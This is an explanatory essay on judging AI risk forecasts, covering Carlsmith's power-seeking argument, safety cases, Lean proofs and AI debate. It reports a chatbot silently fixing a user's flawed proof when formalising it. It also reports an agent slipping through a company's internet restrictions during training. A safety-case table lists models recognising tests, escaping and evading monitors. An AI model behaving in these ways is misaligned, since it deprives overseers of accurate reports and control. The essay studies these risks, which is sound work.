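Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides had not simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the results was less sure, pointing out that the concerned group's own summary began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and that the sceptics' summary of the group's argument left this claim out.

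A better explanation is that the two groups agreed on much of the data but disagreed about the warrants. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after people arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. No test result due by 2030 is likely to settle whether the fate of those mammals is a good comparison for the effect of AI on people.

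Exchanging reasons made the disagreement easier to examine but did not reduce it much. It showed that these people did not need to argue about whether powerful AI is coming. It also produced questions whose answers will be evidence for or against each side within a few years. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so even after weeks of argument they still treated other people's estimates as evidence.

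The Institute has also tried to find better cruxes by interviewing people one at a time. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would shift their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

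A good question needs an answer that is both uncertain and important. Suppose someone puts a risk at 5%. One event has an even chance of happening, and she would raise her estimate to 7% if it happened and lower it to 3% if it didn't, a change of two points either way. Another event would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 1% chance of happening, and she would lower her estimate to about 4.5% if it didn't happen. The second event would change her estimate by only 0.9 points on average, so asking about the first is more useful. McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate score, expressed as a percentage of what someone would learn from an oracle who knew whether the extinction would happen.

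On this score, the interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The best question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause large-scale deaths and the world would respond ineffectually. It scored 6.3%, while the best question from the forecasting sites scored 0.28%. These figures are rough because there were only eight forecasters and some of their judgements were very quick. Even the best question would give them only a small fraction of the information the oracle could.

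The interviews took so much labour that McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full process only for especially important subjects. They suggest that language models might reduce the labour by doing some of the work. An AI forecaster could also publish its estimate for 2050 with a list of the events before 2030 that would change it most, and what the estimate would become if each happened. Readers would then have something to check within a few years.

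## Risk estimates built from stated premises

FutureSearch's system gave only reasons for its forecast about colds, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a probability for every step of its argument, so readers can calculate the conclusion themselves. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. An existential catastrophe here is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The number is out of date, since he published it in April 2021 and raised it a year later, but few forecasts of catastrophe are laid out in such detail.

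### Six premises and their product

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand with reasonable accuracy what they could gain from power over people. Each probability below is conditional on all the premises above it.

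| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
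| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

It may help to picture 1,000 possible futures. People can build APS systems in 650 of them, and have strong incentives to do so in 520. The third premise leaves 208 futures, the fourth 135, the fifth 54 and the last 51. In symbols, with a vertical bar for "given":

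*P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5) ≈ 5.1%*

Carlsmith explains why most of these numbers aren't higher or lower. On the third premise, he expects trouble because developers select AI systems for how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But he also expects tests to expose many problems before release, and fifty years is a long time to find solutions. He would put the fourth premise above 65% if he didn't expect smaller failures to give people some warning. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humanity losing all its power.

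The first premise has much less support. The 65% comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on his colleagues' investigations and on expert opinion. The report doesn't discuss that forecast, so the argument still contains an estimate without its reasoning.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new values for the six premises. He could have doubled the original 5.1% by raising either the third premise or the fifth from 40% to 80%. A higher third premise would mean he had become more pessimistic about designing safe systems, and a higher fifth would mean the same about people regaining control after things go wrong. The new total doesn't help a foundation choose between research on AI design and plans for emergencies, because it doesn't show which premises changed.

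### What a reader can dispute

Adding ten percentage points to every premise, with the last capped at 100%, gives

*75% × 90% × 50% × 75% × 50% × 100% ≈ 13%*

Subtracting ten points from each gives 1.6%. The highest answer is about eight times the lowest, and hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the right figure for the third premise is 30%, 40% or 50%. Carlsmith tried more extreme values and got answers from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he is thinking about.

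A ten-point change in a premise's probability matters more when that probability is low. Going from 40% to 50% raises the final estimate by a quarter, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth. A reader with time to investigate only one or two premises might therefore begin with the third and fifth, where a small error changes the estimate most.

Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own forecasts, so someone who thinks that AI progress since 2021 has made the first premise certain can replace his 65% with 100%. This raises the overall estimate to 7.9% if the other values stay the same, but they may not. His 40% for the third premise depends partly on having fifty years to learn how to build safe systems, so a reader who expects APS systems in 2030 should probably raise that figure too.

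The sixth premise is partly a moral judgement, which a reader given only the 5% estimate could not see. Carlsmith doubts that AI systems clever enough to take power would also be wise enough to use it well. He says that a machine programmed to lose at chess won't come to see, as it gets more intelligent, that it ought to win. Someone who disagreed and changed only this premise to 50% would get an overall estimate of 2.7%, and measuring AI capabilities would not settle the disagreement.

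Other researchers can also collect evidence for one premise at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's, but it has separate claims for misalignment (a conflict between a system's goals and people's) and power-seeking, which his third premise combines. Separating them is useful because an experiment could show that systems pick up the wrong goals without showing that they seek power to achieve those goals.

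Some disagreements will turn out to be about words. Carlsmith admits that his premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market. If one reader puts the third premise at 20% and another puts it at 60%, they may disagree only about what "much harder" means.

### Premises that depend on each other

The multiplication works only if each premise's probability is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. Suppose three premises all depend on whether it is hard to control an AI system's goals, which is itself a 50–50 question. Each premise has an 80% chance of being true if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy, so each has a 50% chance when considered separately. Multiplying those separate estimates gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three are true is 51% if control is hard and 0.8% if it is easy, which averages to 26%.

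Treating the premises as independent halved the risk estimate. The correct calculation is 50% × 68% × 76%. If the first premise is true, control is probably hard, so the second becomes more likely. If both are true, the third becomes more likely still.

Carlsmith tries to allow for this, and says that the second and third premises make the fourth much more likely. He also warns that people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. A reader can agree to assume the first three and still judge the fourth in the world she actually expects, where the first three are probably false.

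Dependence between premises can also lower a risk. A trillion dollars of damage would make the fifth premise less likely by frightening governments into acting, but more likely because it would mean that powerful systems had already got past their safeguards. The 40% has to account for both effects, and a reader who thinks Carlsmith has underestimated how strongly governments would react can dispute that figure.

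### Routes that the premises leave out

A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. A system that lacked one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. The full calculation is

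*P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and all six true) + P(catastrophe | not all six true) × P(not all six true)*

He would add a percentage point or two for these other routes. Since at least one premise is false in about 95% of futures, he is in effect giving those futures a 1–2% chance of such a catastrophe. A reader who put that chance at 5% would add almost five points, nearly doubling the estimate.

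Even the full calculation covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power. It leaves out, for example, a dictator who uses obedient AI systems to take over the world. Adapting the argument to AIRO's question would mean adding such scenarios. It would also mean replacing the last two premises, because AIRO's headline event requires 800 million deaths rather than a loss of human power.

### Too many steps

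Some critics think the structure of the argument makes its risk estimate too low. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter pointed out that a 5% risk implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and considered that far too confident.

People tend to find middling probabilities reasonable, but multiplying many of them always gives a small number. Six premises at 60% each give 4.7%. If the true figure for each is 80%, the right answer is 26%, yet nobody checking the premises one at a time would have found 60% absurd. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. An author could deliberately get a small answer by splitting a claim into more and more steps, as long as readers were reluctant to give any step 98% or 99%.

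Carlsmith replies that putting an argument into fewer steps can hide how many conditions must hold for its conclusion to be true. Someone who forecasts the catastrophe directly may picture one vivid story and forget that each part might not happen. Some events do depend on many conditions, and giving them a low probability isn't a fallacy.

He also reworked the argument with three premises to see whether the number of steps had affected his answer. He assigned a probability of 65% that people could build APS systems, 35% that safe ones would be much harder to build, and 20% that the unsafe ones would then cause a catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because, as he says, he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

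The two versions are slightly inconsistent. If all six of the original premises are true, so are all three of the new ones, so the shorter version can't be less likely than the longer one. Its probability should be at least 5.1%. The difference is well within what Carlsmith calls noise, but readers can notice it only because he published the premises behind each estimate.

A deeper objection is that Carlsmith may have divided the wrong outcome into premises. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that his premises encourage people to think about avoiding a catastrophe, when they should be thinking about how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. It compares this to a complaint by Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, that it may be more natural to see the risk as something that can come about in many ways than as something that requires many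 conditions. Suppose that reaching safety takes four achievements, each with a 70% chance given the ones before. The chance of all four is 24%, so the same habit of choosing middling numbers now makes safety look unlikely. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration reasoned similarly when it argued that survival requires many things to go right. But a world that misses one of the four achievements may still avoid catastrophe by luck, even if it remains in danger for decades.

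*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how a bias toward overestimating small probabilities inflates the total when someone adds up separate routes to a disaster. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 1% chance, the total risk is 10%. Someone who estimates each at 3%, which still sounds modest, will get 30%.

Each form therefore biases a careless forecaster's estimate in a predictable direction. Forecasters can check for this by estimating both the chance of catastrophe by 2070 and the chance of avoiding one, then re-examining their premises if the total is far from 100%, such as 60% or 130%.

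### When the argument itself may be flawed

All of this assumes that the author hasn't made some mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for one. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound, in the sense that its theory, its model and its calculations are good enough for the purpose. Either A is true or it isn't, so

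*P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)*

The probability that X and A are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of X given A. Replacing both terms in this way gives

*P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)*

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers have to estimate for themselves the probability that the argument is flawed and the probability of a catastrophe in that case.

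Suppose a report puts the risk from an experiment at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in ten thousand. Then

*P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷*

or about one in ten million. This is a hundred times the reported risk, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The physicists could refine their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, and the answer would hardly change. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped to assess the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. For the same reason, a number that small tells us almost nothing about the total risk.

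The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database had been retracted, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many seriously flawed papers are also never retracted. An influential safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The calculation took about thirty steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%.

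The study turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions like those in the accelerator hadn't destroyed the Earth or the stars. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was under one in a trillion, which was lower than the original, so a flawed argument doesn't always mean a higher risk.

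A risk estimate can also be wrong because its model is bad, even when the arithmetic is correct, as in WASH-1400's calculation about the relief valves. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. It released the energy of fifteen million tons because their model left out what one of the ingredients would do, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

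The correction can also matter for larger risks. AIRO's median forecast for an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 was 0.47%. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the reasoning behind it is sound, and would put the risk at 3% if it isn't. Then

*P(X) = 0.47% × 0.8 + 3% × 0.2 = 0.376% + 0.6% ≈ 0.98%*

The reader's estimate is twice AIRO's. With a fallback of 0.1%, it would be about 0.4%, which is lower than AIRO's. When the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any fallback is higher, so doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate. When the reported probability is close to certainty, doubt lowers it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent only a one-in-a-billion chance of losing. Someone with no other information should be much less confident that the incumbent will win, because it is far more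 likely that the model is wrong than that the incumbent is that safe.

The correction is harder to apply to AIRO than to a physics calculation because a forecaster may have already allowed for the chance that the argument is wrong. Carlsmith says he tried to allow for general doubts about his picture of the future when he chose his numbers. An AI model might calculate 0.2% from its premises, raise it to 0.47% to allow for error, and publish the higher figure. A reader who then corrected the 0.47% would count the same doubt twice. Readers can't tell from the percentage whether the model has made this allowance, so its rationale should give both numbers.

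### Where the fallback figure could come from

The fallback is usually the hardest number to find. A natural choice is the reader's estimate before seeing the argument. This is reasonable if the flaw is a misplaced decimal point, which has no bearing on the hazard, but less reasonable if the flaw is in the theory that made the experiment look safe. For example, if physicists were wrong that tiny black holes evaporate, people should worry about black holes more than they did before anyone mentioned evaporation.

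A second argument can sometimes cover the case where the first one fails. Ord and colleagues praise Steven Giddings and Mangano's assessment of the risk that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Giddings and Mangano argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. One that didn't would have to lose its electric charge quickly to be dangerous when natural ones are harmless, and known physics suggests it couldn't. If it could, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments were independent and each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. These three share a good deal of physics, so the real chance is higher, though still much lower than for any of them alone.

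A reader could compare AIRO's forecast with that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of human experts, if the panel had answered the same question. But if the AI models had read the panel's forecasts and followed them, both figures might reflect the same mistake.

When no fallback is convincing, a decision-maker can work backwards from the decision. Suppose an official would act if the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were at least 1%, and gives AIRO's reasoning an 80% chance of being sound. The fallback would then have to be at least 3.1% to justify acting. The official only has to judge whether the risk would be above or below 3.1% if AIRO's models were badly wrong, which is still difficult but easier than choosing an exact number.

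Ord and colleagues did the same for the collider. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of destroying the Earth had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

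### Safety cases and the reasons they may fail

Engineers have developed a form of argument, the safety case, that takes such doubts into account. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it similarly and proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain their decisions. A safety case divides a top claim into subclaims and supports each with evidence. It should also list and answer defeaters, which are reasons the support may fail.

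Unlike Carlsmith's argument, which ends in a probability, a safety case concludes that the risk is acceptable. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, preferably before seeing the results. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) follow the usual practice of separating this decision from estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. They also warn that new safety practices for advanced AI often fit badly with established risk management.

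On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. OpenAI wants these documents to eventually become full safety cases, but concedes that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

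This invented example shows what part of a safety case for such a run might look like. Its top claim is that the chance of the run causing harm outside the company is low enough for the run to continue.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet | Other AI models attacked the barriers and failed | The model in training has become a better hacker than the attackers |
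| The model doesn't try to escape | It made no attempt during tests | It recognised the tests |
| Monitoring software notices misbehaviour | It caught 97% of planted examples | Real misbehaviour would be subtler than the examples |
| Staff stop the run in time | They responded quickly in drills | An alarm comes at night and nobody answers |

All four defeaters are undercutters, in Pollock's terms. For example, if the model had recognised that it was being tested, its good behaviour in the tests would give the company little evidence about how it would behave elsewhere.

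OpenAI's guidelines address several problems like these. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they recommend attacking the barriers with versions of the model from the training run itself, tracking whether models recognise tests, and setting limits on that recognition beyond which the run would be blocked. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm in time. Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run.

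The first subclaim in the table had already failed in practice. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a news report that OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models because an AI agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mowshowitz doubts the proposed safety cases would be enough, but thinks fully adopting them would be a great improvement on current practice. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases as a process and now required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

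A company that wants to train its model has an incentive to stop looking for defeaters early. Ord and colleagues recommend appointing a second team to argue that the danger is real, and having the two teams criticise each other repeatedly. Even then, the list will contain only the defeaters that somebody has thought of, so a safety case that answers every known defeater still needs the correction for a possible flaw in its argument.

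### Confidence in numbers or in words

People who write safety cases can state their confidence in each subclaim as a probability, as Carlsmith does, or in words such as "high confidence". Carlsmith prefers numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" makes it hard for people to see whether they disagree. Words can also hide how doubts add up. If a safety case needs ten independent subclaims to be true, and "high confidence" in each means 95%, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, which is probably lower than a manager would expect after reading "high confidence" ten times.

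But numbers can make a safety case look much stronger than it is. Suppose a company has three layers of protection, each of which fails 10% of the time in tests. Multiplying gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail together. Now suppose one model in twenty can defeat all three, and the remaining failures are independent. Each layer still fails 10% of the time, but the chance that all three fail is about 5%, fifty times as high. OpenAI relies on several layers so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. How much this helps depends on whether the same model could get past them all.

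A good safety case would use numbers for what people have counted, such as the share of planted examples of misbehaviour that a monitor caught, and include the number of examples. Those counts don't show whether real misbehaviour would resemble the examples. An engineer could call that 70% likely, but the figure may rest only on her judgement, and the manager would learn more from "we have not tested this". She can still try 50% and 90% to see whether the decision would change. If the run would be acceptable at 90% but not at 50%, the company should test more realistic examples before it continues.

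## Checks that cost less than redoing the work

Checking a safety case thoroughly can take almost as much work as writing it. For some questions, though, confirming an answer can take a tiny fraction of the time needed to find it.

Suppose a teacher asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 1,022,117. A pupil who tries dividing by each prime number in turn will fail 168 times before reaching 1,009. Anyone given the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, can confirm it with one multiplication, regardless of where it came from. The two factors are a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer with far less work than finding it took.

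A party's guest list can also be easier to check than to find. Suppose a host has thirty possible guests and a hundred rules, such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". There are more than a billion possible guest lists, but checking one against the rules takes a few minutes. Computer scientists call this kind of problem 3-SAT. Nobody has found a method that solves every large case quickly, or proved that none exists. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had found a faster method than most experts had thought possible. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that even this method wouldn't be fast enough to settle whether 3-SAT can be solved quickly.

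If no guest list satisfies the rules, the host may have no short way to prove it. Claims about safety are often hard to prove for the same reason. A hacker can prove that a company's network is vulnerable by breaking in while the company watches, but no single demonstration can prove that there is no way in.

### What a proof checker checks

A mathematical proof ought to be a certificate too, but experts can take months to read a long one. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. The author writes a formal statement and its proof, and Lean turns the proof into a fully explicit form. A small program called the kernel then checks whether the rules of logic allow every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The author can be careless or dishonest, because the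 kernel should reject any bad step. *What is the kernel?* explains that keeping the kernel small makes the whole system more trustworthy.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's definitions and axioms, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). A programmer who represents bank balances as natural numbers could therefore get an accepted proof that no customer is ever overdrawn, even when some customers owe the bank money.

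Authors can also add their own axioms, or write "sorry" in place of an unproved step. A Lean command lists everything a proof assumes, so a reader can catch both. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends the same precautions for unreviewed AI-written proofs as for proofs by someone trying to cheat. A person writes the formal statement separately. A tool called comparator then builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and can run it through a second, independently written checker. The user still has to trust the logic, the tool, the isolation and the wording of the statement, and to assume that the checkers don't all have bugs that let the same bad proof through.

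That last assumption failed in July 2026. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes a bug, discovered by Ramana Kumar, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything, even a contradiction. The recommended second checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Days earlier, Lean's developers had fixed a less serious kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, 2026). These bugs are a reason for caution, but hardly a reason to go back to checking every proof by hand. The same small program checks every Lean proof, so each repair makes all of them more reliable, whereas finding a mistake in one written proof does little to make other written proofs more reliable.

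### 722 manuscripts, and Lean proofs for some of them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents them as new results on open problems. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs.

For the others, somebody has to read the argument. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700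 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he worries about the majority that lack Lean proofs and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The model needed the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result, while a human referee can spend weeks on a single paper. AI systems can therefore produce unformalised proofs much faster than people can check them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, was easier to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that all ten results had Lean proofs, so a reader who only wanted to know whether they were true could study the formal statements and skip most of the 249 pages. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell,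 thinks OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first in October too.

Even those results needed some human checking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Comparing about 156 pairs of statements is tedious but far quicker than refereeing the proofs. The paper also noted that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI hasn't published the failures, which makes the model's general ability harder to judge but doesn't affect the validity of any Lean proof it produced.

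A Lean proof can also be correct when the written argument beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the expression equals 1 there. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot quietly used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Because the theorem is true, Lean's acceptance could easily have hidden the mistake in the user's argument.

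Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An AI seems to have solved this Millennium Problem in September. The model took about 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In one place the written paper states a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves, and in another both the arguments and the bounds differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So a mathematician could have good grounds for believing the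 theorem and still not know whether the published explanation works.

OpenAI has also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. It had not published the 1,147-page proof when the Hindustan Times described it. Five physicists were deciding what to do with the proof and wanted to be convinced that it was correct. Until it is published, everyone else has only OpenAI's word, just as they have only an AI's word for a risk estimate given without its reasoning.

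### Questions that a bluffer can't keep answering

A certificate is something to read. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which the checker asks questions instead. Suppose Peter has two maps, each showing thousands of towns and the roads between them. He tells Vera that the maps have different structures, so that nobody could turn one into the other by moving and renaming the towns. If the structures were the same, he could give her a list matching each town to its counterpart, but nobody knows a short certificate that always works for showing that they differ. Vera can test him like this:

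1. She tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the maps.
2. She moves and renames its towns at random, and shows Peter the result.
3. Peter tells her which map she started from.
4. She compares his answer with the coin.

If the structures differ and Peter can recognise them, he is right every time. If they are the same, Vera's new map is equally likely to have come from either, so Peter can only guess, however clever he is. He has a 50% chance of passing one round, 25% of passing two, and about one in a million of passing twenty.

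*P(a false claim passes n rounds) = (1/2)ⁿ*

Each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 2, so by Bayes' rule it doubles Vera's odds that Peter's claim is true. If she starts at 2%, or odds of 1:49, ten correct answers multiply her odds by 1,024, to about 21:1, or 95%. The four independent alarms discussed earlier raised a reader's estimate by a similar amount, but the reader had to guess how reliable and how independent they were. Vera knows both for her questions because she chose them and tossed the coins herself.

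A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Manuel Blum devised one in the 1980s. Peter now claims to know a round trip that visits every town on one of the maps exactly once. Such a trip can be extremely hard to find. Peter wants to convince Vera that he knows one without revealing the route.

Peter gives each town a random code name. For every pair of towns, he writes "road" or "no road" on a slip, locks it in a box, and labels the box with the two code names. Vera then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Peter opens every box and reveals which town each code name stands for, and Vera checks that the slips match the map. If it lands tails, he opens only the boxes along his route, and Vera checks that each contains "road" and that together they form a loop through all the code names.

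If Peter doesn't know a route, he can prepare for heads by copying the map honestly, or for tails by inventing roads that form a loop. He can't prepare for both, because boxes that would pass both tests would contain a real route. So he fails at least half the time, and if he passes twenty rounds, each with new names and new boxes, Vera can be almost certain that he knows a route.

She still has no idea where the route goes. After heads, she has seen a renamed copy of a map she already had. After tails, she has seen a loop of meaningless code names, which would look much the same for any route. She could have produced either by herself. A film of the test wouldn't convince anyone else, because she and Peter could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand.

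This is the clearest exception to the demand to see the reasoning behind a conclusion. It depends on Peter and Vera agreeing exactly what the claim is, and on Peter being unable to predict the coin or change the slips after the toss. On a computer, cryptography replaces the locked boxes, so Vera also has to assume that Peter can't break it. Above all, the method needs a mathematical guarantee that anyone making a false claim will fail each round with at least some known probability. A racing tipster who picks twenty winners has also passed twenty tests, but there is no such guarantee of how often an unskilled tipster would fail.

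### Why a 6% risk has no certificate

We could write the invented argument for AIRO's 6% in Lean, and the kernel would confirm almost instantly that 30% times 20% is 6%. It would also accept 3% and 2%, with a product of 0.06%, because logic can't determine whether the premises are right. They are predictions about what engineers will build and how governments and machines will behave.

A new fact can also always change a probability, even if every earlier fact was correct, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever people discover later. One laboratory test for arsenic outweighed years of families drinking from the well without apparent harm. A certificate for 6% would therefore have to establish that nobody has overlooked anything important, which is harder than proving that there is no way into a computer network.

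Someone then has to weigh the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and concerned experts gave different weight to the fate of large mammals as evidence, and neither side made a mistake that a proof checker's kernel could reject. An interactive proof wouldn't help either, because nobody knows of a question that a forecaster would get wrong half the time if they had given some other number when the right estimate was 0.6%.

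An official can still check parts of a forecast without redoing all of it. A program can repeat the arithmetic, and a security researcher can demonstrate an escape from a supposedly sealed computer. Cryptographers could in principle show that a named model produced the forecast from a particular confidential file, without revealing the file. The official would then know that nobody had tampered with the forecast, but not whether it was reliable.

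### Two AI systems and a judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed a way to make answers easier to check when they have no certificate. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the more truthful and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

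The judge needs to check only the points on which the AIs disagree. Suppose one AI tells the city that the school air filters will reduce pupils' colds by 20%, and the other estimates 12%. They may agree about the survey and the trial, and disagree only about whether teachers will stop opening windows. The judge can then skip hundreds of pages and check whether teachers stopped opening windows in schools that already had filters.

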